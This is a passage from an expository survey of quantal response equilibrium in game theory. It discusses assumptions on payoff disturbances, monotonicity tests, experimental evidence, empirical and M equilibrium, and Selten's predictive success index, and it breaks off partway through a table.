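The circle construction works because the researcher can choose how the two disturbances depend on each other. Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, study players who don't know this dependence. Their example is a retailer choosing among several prices. The retailer can learn from past sales how much profits vary at each price. But it sees only the profit at the price it charged, so it can't learn whether a good day for one price would also have been a good day for another.

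In their model, each player has a set of possible joint distributions for the disturbances. The player adopts the distribution that gives the highest expected value for whichever action turns out best, and then chooses as in QRE. The players are optimistic in that they expect at least one of their actions to turn out well.

Gui and Taşkesen prove that this model can fit any frequencies strictly between zero and one if the researcher can give players any sets of distributions she likes. She can give each player a set containing only the distribution from Haile and colleagues' theorem, which leaves the player nothing to be optimistic about. Gui and Taşkesen also prove that the model is falsifiable if the researcher fixes each disturbance's own distribution (its marginal distribution) in advance and leaves only the dependence between disturbances open.

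The earlier example helps explain the second result. Action 1 is worth 2 less than action 2, and both disturbances are uniform from −15 to 15. The most optimistic belief is that ε₁ = −ε₂, so one disturbance is high whenever the other is low. The player then chooses action 1 when 2ε₁ > 2, which has probability 14/30, or about 47%. Haile and colleagues' construction gave 90% with the same two marginal distributions.

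Without optimism, fixing the marginal distributions of the disturbances would rule out little. A researcher who could still choose how the disturbances depend on each other could produce any frequency for action 1 from zero to about 93%, with zero occurring if they always moved together. The model makes an exact prediction because optimism determines this dependence.

Gui and Taşkesen prove falsifiability with a game in which every outcome has the same payoffs, so Nash equilibrium rules nothing out. In their model, however, the fixed marginal distributions lead to a single prediction. With two actions and the uniform disturbances above, the model predicts a frequency of 50% for each action, so a true frequency of 60% would refute it.

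The result depends on fixing the marginal distributions before seeing the choices. A researcher with the retailer's records could estimate them from past profits, but an experimenter has no records of a player's disturbances. Gui and Taşkesen illustrate the model with calculations and simulated games, so they don't face this problem. In one of their examples, with exponential disturbances, the probability of each action is proportional to η × exp(*u*/γ), where *u* is its expected payoff, γ measures the noise, and η is a positive weight that comes from the action's marginal distribution. If the researcher could choose the weights after seeing the data, she could again match any frequencies strictly between zero and one.

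## Which extra assumptions make the disturbed theory testable, and do they hold?

QRE makes predictions about a single game if a researcher restricts how the disturbances of a player's different actions relate to each other. If she restricts only how the disturbances can change from one game to another, she needs data from several games to test the theory.

### Exchangeable disturbances

A player's disturbances are exchangeable if relabelling the player's actions leaves the disturbances' joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are correlated normal disturbances if they all have the same mean and variance and every pair has the same correlation. The two disturbances in the previous section's circle construction have the same distribution but aren't exchangeable, because ε₁ is larger 90% of the time and swapping the labels would change that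 to 10%.

In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree and colleagues prove that exchangeability of the disturbances implies payoff monotonicity, meaning that a player's actions rank the same by frequency as by expected payoff. If two actions have the same expected payoff, swapping their labels changes neither the payoffs nor the distribution of the disturbances, so the player must choose them equally often. If the payoff of one action then rises, the player chooses it more often and the other less often, so the action with the higher payoff is chosen more frequently.

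For the matching game with rewards of 9 and 1, the earlier proof that Row favours Up under logit QRE relies only on monotonicity, so Row must still play Up at least half the time. Left is then no better than Right for Column, so Column plays Left at most half the time. Column must also play Left at least 1/10 of the time, since otherwise Row would prefer Down.

Monotonicity therefore restricts the frequencies to a rectangle, with Up between 1/2 and 1 and Left between 1/10 and 1/2. The rectangle covers one fifth of all possible pairs of frequencies, and the Nash equilibrium is one of its corners. If the large reward is *X* instead of 9, the rectangle covers (*X* − 1)/(4(*X* + 1)) of the possible pairs, which is never more than a quarter. At *X* = 1, only one point remains, where both players choose each action half the time.

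The 64% and 23% that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber observed fall inside the rectangle. The results of Goeree and Holt's matching games with 320 and 44 cents also fall inside their own rectangles. Frequencies picked at random for these two games would land in both rectangles only about 4% of the time. In Goeree and Holt's symmetric version, monotonicity requires exactly 50% for both players, and the observed 48% is as close to that as 25 choices can get.

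But monotonicity failed in the game that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey designed to separate risk aversion from noise, where Column players chose the safe action 65% of the time. Monotonicity alone implies that they would choose it at most half the time, so the result rejects exchangeable disturbances as well as i.i.d. ones, if players care only about expected money.

Goeree and colleagues show for a similar matching game that logit QRE with a separate λ for each player can produce every point inside the rectangle. The earlier estimates of λ, 0.44 for Row and 4.3 for Column, were therefore bound to fit perfectly once the data satisfied monotonicity, so the perfect fit is not evidence for the logit formula.

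### Regular QRE

A researcher can also skip the disturbances and restrict players' responses directly. Goeree and colleagues call a QRE regular if each player's response to expected payoffs satisfies four axioms:

- **Interiority:** every action has a positive probability.
- **Continuity:** choice probabilities change smoothly as payoffs change.
- **Responsiveness:** if the payoff of one action rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses that action more often.
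- **Monotonicity:** the player chooses an action with a higher payoff more often than one with a lower payoff.

Friedman and Mauersberger describe interiority and continuity as technical axioms that data can't falsify. Responsiveness doesn't restrict the frequencies in a single game, because the researcher sees how each player responds to only one set of payoffs. A test of regular QRE on one game therefore tests only monotonicity.

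One reason to start from the axioms is that adding disturbances to payoffs implies, among other things, that choices can't change if every payoff rises by the same amount. Goeree and colleagues doubt this, because a person who would rarely make a 25-cent error in a decision about pennies might often make one in a decision about hundreds of dollars. Regular QRE allows for rules under which choices do change, such as Luce's rule, which satisfies all four axioms when payoffs are positive.

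### When monotonicity fails

Monotonicity sounds almost like common sense, but fairly ordinary disturbances can violate it when a player has three or more actions.

One cause is that some payoffs are harder to judge than others. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The disturbances are independent and normal, with a variance of 10 for the first action and 0.01 for the other two. The player almost never chooses the action worth 2, because the action worth 3 nearly always beats it. But the action worth 1 has the highest total about 26% of the time, whenever its disturbance is large enough. (The paper puts this at about one half, which would take a much larger variance.)

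Another cause is similarity between options. Suppose the commuter can take a train, a red bus or a blue bus. The buses run the same route, and each is worth 0.1 more to her than the train. Whatever makes one bus attractive on a given morning makes the other attractive too, so the buses share one disturbance. With logit noise and λ = 1, she takes a bus on 52.5% of mornings, or about 26% for each colour if she boards whichever comes first. She takes the train, her worst option, on the other 47.5%, more often than either bus. The objection to treating such options as independent goes back to a 1960 review by the economist Gerard Debreu, according to Haile and colleagues. Games can also have similar actions. In the traveler's dilemma, whatever leads someone to overrate 299 probably leads them to overrate 298.

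Neither problem arises with two actions. If the two disturbances are independent and normal with different variances, the action with the higher expected payoff is still chosen more often, because each disturbance is equally likely to be the larger.

A preference for one label is a problem with any number of actions. Hoelzemann and colleagues estimated that people in their matching experiment overrated the action at the top of the screen by about €3, or about 6% of the largest reward. So someone could choose the top action more often than not even when it was worth €2 less. An experimenter can largely avoid this problem by shuffling the positions. Each person may still prefer the top position, but over many rounds every action appears there about equally often.

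In 2005, Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people's choices violate monotonicity. The Row players' choices in Friedman and Ward's later experiment provide some such evidence.

### Symmetry between players

Monotonicity compares one player's actions but doesn't restrict how noisy Row is compared with Column. Friedman and Mauersberger add this comparison in symmetric QRE, which combines the four axioms with three more: players with the same number of actions respond to payoffs in the same way, adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change that player's behavior, and the names of the actions don't matter.

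The assumption that players respond alike holds for the average player in each role if the experimenter assigns people to roles at random, even when some people are more careful than others.

For games with two actions per player, Friedman and Mauersberger prove that frequencies form a symmetric QRE exactly when they form a regular QRE and the player with higher stakes also behaves more extremely. A player's stakes are the difference in expected payoff between their two actions, and their behaviour is more extreme the further its frequencies are from 50%.

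In the matching game, this reduces the allowed share of the square from 20% to about 12%, which no longer includes the observed frequencies of 64% for Up and 23% for Left. At those frequencies, Row has 13 cents at stake and Column less than 3, yet Row plays its better action less often than Column does (64% of the time versus 77%). The nearest frequencies that symmetric QRE allows are roughly 70% for Up and 30% for Left, and Row played Up less than 70% of the time in all six sessions.

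Dividing each player's payoffs by that player's largest reward removed most of the gap between the two players' λs, and it would help here too. Column's stakes would then be about twice Row's, so Column, whose play is more extreme, would also have more at stake.

Friedman and Mauersberger tested the theory on 16 matching games from two earlier studies, including McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's. For each game, they found the frequencies closest to the data that a theory allows and tested whether those could have generated the data. They conclude that symmetric QRE does nearly as well as regular QRE, although its predictions are much more precise. This is a good result for the symmetry axioms, because regular QRE allows a larger region of frequencies, which always contains a point at least as close to the data. The failures followed a pattern, which they think may reflect how complicated the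 game looks from each role.

Symmetry also removes some strange predictions. Suppose several people each decide whether to volunteer at a cost to themselves, and everyone benefits if at least one does. Regular QRE can allow people with high costs to volunteer more often than people with low costs, but symmetric QRE rules this out.

### Invariance and the rank test

The usual assumption for comparing games is invariance, which means the disturbances have the same distribution whatever the payoffs are. Invariance doesn't imply exchangeability, because it allows a player to favour the top of the screen as long as she does so by the same amount in every game.

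Haile and colleagues use invariance to derive a test based on what they call rank-cumulative probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Calculate each action's expected payoff in both games from the opponents' observed frequencies.
2. Order the actions by how much their payoffs rose from the first game to the second.
3. Add up the frequencies in that order. None of the running totals may be lower in the second game than in the first.

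Here is an example with made-up numbers.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff, first game | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Expected payoff, second game | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Frequency, first game | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Frequency, second game | 38% | 45% | 17% |

The payoffs changed by +3, +1 and −1. Under QRE with invariant disturbances, whatever their distribution, neither A's frequency nor the combined frequency of A and B can then fall. The combined frequency rose from 75% to 83%, but A's fell from 40% to 38%. If a fall like this were too large to be chance, it would reject QRE with invariant disturbances.

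To see why, suppose the player draws the same disturbances in both games. If A had the highest total in the first game, it must also have the highest in the second, because no other action gained as much. Similarly, if either A or B had the highest total in the first game, one of them must have the highest in the second, because both gained more than C. The test makes no prediction about B alone, because B gained more than C but less than A.

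With two actions, the test requires only that a player not choose an action less often when its advantage grows. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's data allow a rough check. When they quadrupled Row's payoffs, Column's frequency of Left barely changed, so Up's advantage grew from 15 cents to 60. Yet Row played Up slightly less often. The fall may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the increase we would expect under invariance. Risk aversion would weaken this evidence. With *r* = 0.44, Row is nearly indifferent when Column plays Left 25% of the time, so the advantage is tiny and stays small when payoffs are quadrupled.

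Haile and colleagues accept that invariance may be too strong if disturbances grow with the stakes. But if disturbances grew in exact proportion to payoff differences, mistakes that lose a large payoff would be as common as those that lose a small one, and QRE would lose much of its appeal. They suggest a weaker assumption, that a player's disturbances don't depend on the opponents' payoffs. The researcher then changes only Column's payoffs and observes how Row plays. Row's own payoffs stay the same, but Row's expected payoffs change because Column plays differently.

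Tests based on Block–Marschak polynomials compare games in which a player has different sets of actions. They check, for example, whether removing one action ever makes the player choose another less often, which the theory rules out. These tests need a weaker assumption than invariance, but they suit only games where removing an action doesn't change the expected payoffs of the player's other actions, such as games where the player moves first and the opponent sees the move.

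### Cyclic monotonicity

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, turned the idea of comparing games into a formal statistical test that doesn't assume any particular distribution. The test uses a property called cyclic monotonicity. For two games, it requires that

Σⱼ (change in action *j*'s expected payoff) × (change in action *j*'s frequency) ≥ 0.

The inequality holds because a player with invariant disturbances behaves as if choosing frequencies to maximise expected payoff minus a function of those frequencies that is the same in every game. In the first game, the frequencies the player chose there must do at least as well as those chosen in the second, and in the second game the reverse must hold. Adding the two requirements cancels the function's values and leaves the inequality. Allen and Rehbeck's players, who enjoy randomising, satisfy it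 for the same reason.

In the example with actions A, B and C, the sum is 3 × (−0.02) + 1 × 0.10 + (−1) × (−0.08) = 0.12, so the data pass this test. They fail the rank test, but here the changes in B and C outweigh the fall in A. Melo and colleagues say that their inequality implies the rank condition when there are two games, but this example shows that it doesn't with three actions. With more than two games, the test also checks longer cycles, such as from the first game to the second, to the third and back to the first.

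Melo and colleagues ran four card games with 96 students at the University of California, Irvine. The basic version is a smaller form of O'Neill's game, with only a 1, a 2 and a Joker. Row again wins when both play a Joker or when they play different numbers. The winner gets 30 points and the loser 10. The other versions change some of Row's payoffs but never Column's. In Game 3, Row gets 25 points when both play the same number. In Game 4, Row gets 20 when both play a 1.

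The frequencies in the paper show how Row players broke the inequality between those two games.

| Row's card | 1 | 2 | Joker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points, Game 3 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 18.4 |
| Expected points, Game 4 | 17.8 | 19.7 | 17.3 |
| Frequency, Game 3 | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| Frequency, Game 4 | 47% | 22% | 31% |

The 2 lost less value than the other cards, but Row players chose it less than half as often. The sum is about −0.39, when it shouldn't be below zero.

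Choices in Game 4 also violate monotonicity, since the 2 had the highest expected payoff but was chosen least often. Attitudes to risk can't fully explain this. The 2 and the Joker both pay either 30 or 10, and the 2 pays 30 more often, so anyone who prefers more money should prefer the 2. However, only one of the three sessions included Game 4, and only for ten rounds, so these frequencies come from relatively few choices.

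With everyone's choices pooled, the test decisively rejected QRE, with a statistic of 68.2 against a 5% critical value of 30.0. Only the Row players' choices violated any of the inequalities.

Column's own payoffs were the same in all four games, so the Column inequalities need only the weaker assumption that a player's disturbances don't depend on the opponent's payoffs. The Row inequalities need full invariance, which means the disturbances stay the same even when the player's own payoffs change. The pooled results are what we would expect if the weaker assumption holds and full invariance doesn't. They could also come from pooling people who differ, or from Row players who misjudged what Column would do.

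When Melo and colleagues tested each person separately, they rejected quantal response for only 29 of the 96 at the 5% level. Allowing for risk aversion made little difference. They conclude that people differ in their disturbances, which is plausible, but the individual tests may also have missed many violations. Each person played 40 rounds in all, while the smallest samples in the paper's simulations had 1,000. The average person's choices broke 42% of the inequalities, compared with the roughly half that choices unrelated to payoffs would break.

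### Unknown utility and unknown errors

Hoelzemann and colleagues collected more data per person and made fewer assumptions. They had 100 people in Vienna each play 200 matching games, with one reward for each player varying between €10 and €48. They still assumed invariance and expected utility, but not that utility equals money or that errors follow a particular distribution.

The theory is testable despite these unknowns because the gap in expected utility between Row's two actions changes linearly with how often Column plays Left. Suppose the experimenter keeps Row's payoffs fixed, varies Column's, and finds that Row plays Up 55%, 60% and 70% of the time when Column plays Left 12%, 16% and 28% of the time, respectively. The step from 12% to 28% is four times the step from 12% to 16%, so the utility gap must also change by four times as much.

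If the experimenter now changes Row's payoffs and repeats the exercise, Row will reach 55%, 60% and 70% at other frequencies of Left, but the gaps between those frequencies must stay in the same proportions. Frequencies of 20%, 22% and 28% would fit the theory, because the gap between the first and third (8 points) is still four times the gap between the first and second (2 points). If the second frequency were 24% instead, the result would reject the theory, whatever Row's utility function and error distribution are. Hoelzemann and colleagues credit this restriction to Xie and add others that make the test more powerful.

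They applied the test with four sets of assumptions, first to everyone together and then to each participant.

| Assumptions | Test statistic, everyone together | Participants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Utility is money, logit errors | 245.7 | 70% |
| Unknown utility, logit errors | 181.5 | about 50% |
| Utility is money, unknown errors | 94.7 | about 50% |
| Unknown utility, unknown errors | 93.8 | 30% |

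On the pooled data from all participants, the test rejected QRE under all four sets of assumptions, with *p*-values below 0.0001. Dropping the logit formula accounted for most of the fall in the test statistic. The estimated errors were very small or very large more often than they would be under a logit distribution, and moderate less often. Utility was close to the monetary reward, except for rewards above about €40.

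The tests of individual participants, like those of Melo and colleagues, check whether a person responds sensibly to how opponents actually play. They don't check whether the opponents do the same, so they aren't tests of equilibrium.

### A truer theory or a weaker test

The fall from 70% to 30% could mean that the flexible theory is closer to the truth, or that a theory with so much freedom is hard to reject. Hoelzemann and colleagues ran simulations that help separate these explanations. They generated choices from players whose behaviour they knew and recorded how often the test rejected at the 5% level.

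For a single participant with 200 choices, the test kept most of its power.

| Simulated participant | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Responds noisily to the opponent's true frequencies | 8–13% |
| Responds noisily to the wrong beliefs of a level-1 or level-2 player | 94–100% |

The joint test of both players was much weaker with so few choices. When both were level-1 players, it rejected QRE in 26% or 49% of samples, depending on the error distribution. But the 30% figure comes from the test of single participants, so a general lack of power is unlikely to explain it.

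The simulations also suggest that many of the rejections under strict assumptions were mistakes. The simulated players were in a QRE but disliked risk. In samples of 2,000 choices, a joint test that equated their utility with money rejected QRE at least 94% of the time. Wrongly assuming logit errors led to rejection in 33% or 100% of samples, depending on the true error distribution.

The simulated rates allow a rough estimate of how many participants fail to respond to their opponents' true frequencies. If the test rejects about 10% of the people who do respond to them and about 97% of those who don't, an overall rejection rate of 30% implies that somewhat under a quarter of the participants don't. The true share could be higher, because the simulated players with wrong beliefs departed from the theory by a wide margin, and the test would miss a larger share of people who departed from it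 less.

The flexible theory is also weaker. Under it, someone who always overrates the top action by €3 counts as responding correctly, whereas exchangeability would rule that person out. When the test rejects the theory, it can't identify the reason. Hoelzemann and colleagues list concern for the other player's payoff, departures from expected utility and wrong beliefs as possible causes, and disturbances that change with the payoffs could also lead to rejection.

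## Can the extra assumptions rule out ordinary behaviour?

Restrictions on the disturbances make QRE falsifiable, but they can also exclude behaviour that the theory was meant to explain. Velez and Brown prove this for structural QRE, the original version of the theory, which uses random disturbances. If at least one player has three or more actions, any set of structural QRE models that implies payoff monotonicity also excludes some payoff-monotone behaviour.

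The result is a conflict between making a theory falsifiable and keeping it well-specified, meaning able to generate every pattern in the class of behaviour under study. Here the class is payoff-monotone behaviour, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones. With loosely restricted disturbances, structural QRE can fit all such behaviour, but it isn't falsifiable. If the researcher keeps only the disturbances that produce payoff-monotone behaviour in every game, she can reject the theory, but she may have to reject it even when people's behaviour is payoff-monotone.

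The conflict doesn't arise if every player has only two actions, so the matching games are unaffected.

### An example with three actions

Velez and Brown use their three-by-two game from earlier, in which Player 2 should always play *b*₁. If Player 2 plays *b*₁, Player 1 gets 100 from every action. If Player 2 plays *b*₂ by mistake, Player 1 gets 101 from *a*₁, 102 from *a*₂ and 104 from *a*₃.

Suppose Player 2 errs 1% of the time. Player 1's three actions are then worth 100.01, 100.02 and 100.04. Velez and Brown suggest that a careless Player 1 would play them 3%, 35% and 62% of the time, choosing better actions more often.

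Logit QRE can't produce these frequencies. The gap between *a*₂ and *a*₃ is twice the gap between *a*₁ and *a*₂, so the three frequencies must be in the proportions 1 : *t* : *t*³, where *t* = exp(0.01λ). At λ = 0 each action has a frequency of one third. As λ rises, *a*₃ becomes more frequent and the other two actions become less frequent, so *a*₂ never exceeds a third. If *a*₃ is at 62%, the model predicts 24% for *a*₂ and 14% for *a*₁.

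### The six-faced die

Other exchangeable disturbances don't help. If Player 1 draws three disturbances of different sizes, exchangeability makes all six ways of assigning them to the three actions equally likely.

| Disturbance of *a*₁ | Disturbance of *a*₂ | Disturbance of *a*₃ | When does Player 1 choose *a*₂? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Middle | Largest | Never |
| Middle | Smallest | Largest | Never |
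| Largest | Smallest | Middle | Never |
| Middle | Largest | Smallest | If the largest exceeds the smallest by more than 0.02 |
| Smallest | Largest | Middle | If the largest exceeds the middle one by more than 0.02 |
| Largest | Middle | Smallest | Only if the largest exceeds the middle one by less than 0.01 |

In the first three rows, *a*₃ has both a higher payoff and a larger disturbance than *a*₂, so Player 1 doesn't choose *a*₂. The conditions in the last two rows can't both hold. Player 1 therefore chooses *a*₂ on at most two of the six faces. The same is true for any three sizes, so *a*₂ can't have a frequency above one third.

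This limit removes a third of the frequencies for Player 1 that respect the payoff ranking. The limit also depends on the size of the payoff gaps, which payoff monotonicity ignores. If the payoff from *a*₂ when Player 2 errs were 103 instead of 102, the ranking would be the same, but logit QRE could bring the frequency of *a*₂ to almost 35%.

The frequencies of 3%, 35% and 62% are hypothetical. A researcher would need about 6,300 plays to distinguish 35% from a third with 80% power. But under monotonicity, *a*₂ can have any frequency up to a half. If people chose the three actions 2%, 45% and 53% of the time, about 130 plays would be enough to distinguish 45% from a third with the same power.

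### Disturbances that aren't exchangeable

The general theorem doesn't assume exchangeability. It requires only that the model imply monotonicity in every game, and its proof uses what the model would predict in other games. For three actions, the argument goes as follows:

1. If all three actions were worth the same, Player 1 would have to choose each a third of the time. Each action therefore has the largest disturbance in a third of draws.
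2. With the payoffs in the example, *a*₂ loses some of its own third to *a*₃, which is worth 0.02 more. It also gains some of the draws in which *a*₁ has the largest disturbance, because it is worth 0.01 more than *a*₁.
3. Now imagine that *a*₃ is worth 0.02 more than both other actions. Monotonicity makes *a*₁ and *a*₂ equally common, so *a*₃ must take as many draws from *a*₁ as from *a*₂.
4. Imagine instead that *a*₁ is worth 0.01 less than both other actions. Monotonicity makes *a*₂ and *a*₃ equally common, so they must take equally many draws from *a*₁.
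5. An advantage of 0.02 over *a*₁ wins *a*₃ at least as many draws as an advantage of 0.01. In the original game, *a*₂ therefore loses at least as many draws as it gains, and its frequency is at most a third.

Velez and Brown build a similar game for any number of players and three or more actions. With ten actions, the eight ranked in the middle are equally good, and none can be played with a probability above 10%. Monotonicity alone would allow each of them any probability below one ninth, or about 11.1%.

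A researcher can still fit 3%, 35% and 62% with the kind of disturbances Haile and colleagues constructed. But those disturbances would violate monotonicity in some other game, so she would have to give up the property that made the theory testable.

The excluded behaviour can also be close to a Nash equilibrium. In the example, any mix by Player 1 is part of an equilibrium if Player 2 always plays *b*₁. Suppose Player 2 errs less and less often while Player 1 keeps playing the three actions with frequencies 3%, 35% and 62%. Play remains payoff-monotone and gets as close as we like to an equilibrium, but every structural QRE model that implies monotonicity predicts a frequency of *a*₂ that is off by at least 1.7 percentage points. These models can therefore exclude the behaviour even of experienced players who are almost best responding.

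Velez and Brown suggest that the excluded frequencies may not matter if researchers find that behaviour obeys a stronger rule than monotonicity. Otherwise, they suggest, researchers may need to represent noise differently.

### A stronger rule

*Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) examines a stronger rule called bracketing, which means that players who face several unrelated games at once can play each as if it were the only one. Bracketing and monotonicity together leave essentially two theories, Nash equilibrium and logit QRE. Requiring any further property that only one of them has excludes the other.

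The three-action example shows why bracketing is so restrictive. Choices can be payoff-monotone in each game separately without being payoff-monotone when the games are combined. Suppose Player 1 plays the game against two opponents at once, choosing independently in each and playing *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ with frequencies of 3%, 35% and 62%. Playing *a*₁ against the first opponent and *a*₃ against the second is worth 200.05 in total, and Player 1 does this 1.9% of the time. Playing *a*₂ against both is worth only 200.04, but Player 1 does it 12% of the time.

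If utility is money, the evidence against both Nash equilibrium and logit QRE suggests that people violate either bracketing or monotonicity.

### Dropping the disturbances

Regular QRE avoids the paradox because it doesn't require players' responses to come from disturbances. Velez and Brown (2019), in *Empirical equilibrium*, prove that regular QRE can generate any payoff-monotone behaviour in which every action has positive probability.

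One way to do this is with control costs, an idea from the game theorist Eric van Damme in which players find it costly to avoid mistakes. Giving an action a probability *p* costs *f*(*p*), which is infinite at zero and falls ever more slowly as *p* rises. A player chooses probabilities to maximise expected payoff minus the total cost. At the best choice, the payoff gap between any two actions equals the difference between the slopes of *f* at their probabilities.

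To get 3%, 35% and 62% in the example, the slope at 35% must be 0.01 higher than at 3%, and the slope at 62% must be 0.02 higher than at 35%. A curve with slopes of −0.05, −0.04 and −0.02 at those points would work. The slopes only have to rise with the probability, so the same method works for any payoff-monotone frequencies.

The researcher can therefore fit all the behaviour she wanted to study. But to test the control costs, she would have to keep the same curve when the payoffs change.

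### Empirical equilibrium

Velez and Brown also use payoff monotonicity to choose among Nash equilibria. They call a Nash equilibrium an empirical equilibrium if weakly payoff-monotone behaviour can get arbitrarily close to it. Behaviour is weakly payoff-monotone if a player chooses one action more often than another only when the first has a higher expected payoff. Unlike the stricter version, weak monotonicity allows a player to choose a better and a worse action equally often.

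Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But A is never worse than B, so under weak monotonicity each player must choose A at least half the time. Play therefore can't approach both players always choosing B, so this Nash equilibrium is not an empirical equilibrium.

Many older refinements of Nash equilibrium also rule out B here, because they exclude every weakly dominated action, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In the three-action game, they allow Player 1 to choose only *a*₃. Empirical equilibrium allows any mix in which *a*₃ is at least as common as *a*₂ and *a*₂ is at least as common as *a*₁. Velez and Brown defend allowing weakly dominated actions because experiments have repeatedly found people choosing them, as in second-price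 auctions.

Velez and Brown prove that a Nash equilibrium is an empirical equilibrium exactly when regular QRE can approach it as players become perfect maximisers. Structural QRE with monotonicity cannot approach some of these equilibria, including the one with frequencies of 3%, 35% and 62%.

Velez and Brown (2019), in *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions*, apply the idea to two partners who jointly own an object and know each other's values for it. Both bid, and the higher bidder takes the object and pays the other. The payment is the winner's bid in one version and the loser's in the other.

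Suppose the object is worth 80 to one partner and 120 to the other. In the efficient Nash equilibria of both auctions, the compensation can be anything from 40 to 60. Empirical equilibrium narrows this range to roughly 40 to 44 when the winner's bid sets the compensation, and roughly 56 to 60 when the loser's bid does (provided the rules allow bids well above 60). Refinements that exclude all dominated bids predict exactly 40 in the first auction and 60 in the second.

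In Brown and Velez's experiments with these auctions, the effects were in the predicted directions but weaker than those refinements imply. Ordinary Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect any difference between the auctions, so the results are useful evidence for empirical equilibrium. But empirical equilibrium applies only when play is already close to some Nash equilibrium.

### M equilibrium

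Goeree and Louis keep monotonicity but drop the assumption that beliefs are correct. They replace the two assumptions of Nash equilibrium with conditions on rankings:

- Players choose actions more often if they *believe* those actions have higher expected payoffs.
- Players' beliefs rank their actions in the same order as the true expected payoffs do.

An M equilibrium is the largest set of choices and the largest set of beliefs that together satisfy these conditions. In the matching game with rewards of 9 and 1, the set of choices is the rectangle from the previous section, with Up between 1/2 and 1 and Left between 1/10 and 1/2. The set of beliefs is larger. Row can believe any probability of Left above 1/10, because Up is then the better action, as it is given Column's actual choices. Column can believe any probability of Up above 1/2.

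M equilibrium has no parameters to estimate, and it is still falsifiable. With two players and two actions each, an M equilibrium generally covers at most a quarter of all possible choice frequencies. With three actions each, it covers at most 1/36. These limits apply to each M equilibrium, and a game can have several. In Velez and Brown's three-action example, M equilibrium permits the actions to be played 3%, 35% and 62% of the time.

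Goeree and Louis tested the theory with five asymmetric matching games. Nash equilibrium, several versions of QRE and level-*k* each predict the same behaviour in all five. This can happen when games differ only in amounts that a player's own choice doesn't affect. For instance, giving Row an extra 5 whenever Column plays Left doesn't change Up's advantage over Down.

Choices nevertheless differed substantially and significantly across the five games, as did players' stated beliefs. Beliefs also varied from player to player, and they did not match what opponents did in any of the games. These results contradict the other theories, but Goeree and Louis report that the results fit M equilibrium well.

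But M equilibrium doesn't explain why play changed from game to game. In a matching game, the Nash equilibrium fixes the frequencies at which players become indifferent, and these mark the edges of the M equilibrium. Games with the same Nash and QRE predictions therefore have the same M equilibrium. The theory is consistent with all five results but doesn't predict any difference between them.

Goeree and Louis also ran experiments with three actions per player, using games that have one pure Nash equilibrium but several M equilibria. Players' choices and beliefs showed that they had trouble coordinating. Nash equilibrium and QRE give no reason to expect this, because each makes a single prediction in these games.

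### When people violate monotonicity

All these responses depend on payoff monotonicity, or at least a weak form of it. The earlier experiments with risky choices, card games and positions on the screen contain violations.

Monotonicity is especially demanding when players have many actions. In a second-price auction experiment by Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), bidders could choose among 201 bids, so monotonicity restricts 20,100 pairs of bids. Rounding alone could violate it. Suppose an item is worth 47 to a bidder who likes round numbers and bids 50 more often than 48. A bid of 50 wins whenever 48 does, but it sometimes also wins at a price of 49 or 50, which is more than the item is worth to her. She therefore chooses the worse bid more often, which monotonicity rules out.

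Velez and Brown acknowledge violations in these auction data and in an experiment by Cason and colleagues on choosing public projects, so they consider a weaker version of empirical equilibrium that tolerates some violations.

Evidence also suggests that people respond to payoffs in a much weaker sense than ranking every action correctly. Velez and Brown (2019), in *Empirical strategy-proofness*, surveyed experiments on rules that make honesty a dominant strategy, such as the second-price auction. In every data set where they could check, the strategies people used had higher payoffs than the unused ones.

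Velez and Brown's 2026 version of that paper, *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, applies monotonicity to the design of such rules by asking when payoff-monotone behaviour could settle on an equilibrium with the wrong outcome. In a second-price auction, the answer depends on what bidders know about one another.

Suppose the item is worth 80 to one bidder and 50 to the next highest. If everyone knows this, the second bidder can bid 70 at little risk, because the first will probably bid 80 and win. The first then pays 70 instead of 50. If the second bidder doesn't know the other values, a bid of 70 could win at a price of 60. Velez and Brown prove that payoff-monotone behaviour can approach equilibria with the wrong price when bidders know each other's values, but not when each thinks every combination of values is possible.

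The data from Andreoni, Che and Kim follow this pattern.

| | Bidders know only their own value | Bidders know all values |
|---|---|---|
| Bids equal to the bidder's value | 68% | 51% |
| Auctions in which the price equals the second-highest value | 67% | 37% |
| Average gap between the two, last ten rounds | 1.0% | 15.1% |

With only two sessions of this auction, the comparison isn't statistically significant at the session level. The theory also predicts only which equilibria are possible, not how large the gaps should be.

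Andreoni and colleagues attribute the overbidding to spite. If they are right, bidders care about more than money, and their choices needn't be monotone in money. But the result for bidders who don't know each other's values doesn't need full monotonicity. It holds for any equilibrium in which every bidder sometimes bids truthfully, whatever leads them to bid differently at other times.

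## How can an exact theory be compared fairly with a flexible one?

Suppose a population playing the matching game with rewards of 9 and 1 settles on playing Up 52% of the time and Left 11%. Nash equilibrium predicts 50% and 10%, and an experimenter who collects about 5,000 plays from the Row players will probably reject it. Payoff monotonicity allows a rectangle of frequencies that includes this pair, so she will not reject it however many plays she collects. But anyone who had to guess the two frequencies beforehand would have done far better with Nash equilibrium.

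Whether she rejects a theory also depends on the size of the experiment. With 50 plays she would probably reject neither, although both would be as accurate as before. Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal argue that when a model predicts a set of outcomes, such as a set of equilibria, researchers should judge its precision as well as its error rate, because a vague prediction is easier to get right.

### Selten's index

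The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a simple way to combine the two. In *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success* (1991), Selten examines the index

*m* = *r* − *a*,

where *r* is the hit rate, the share of observations that fall inside the theory's prediction, and *a* is the area, the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. A theory that allows everything always scores 1 − 1 = 0.

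In the 90-cent version of the matching game, people played Up 64% of the time and Left 23%. If we treat this as a single observation, the hit rate is either 0 or 1.

| Theory | Hit rate | Area | Index |
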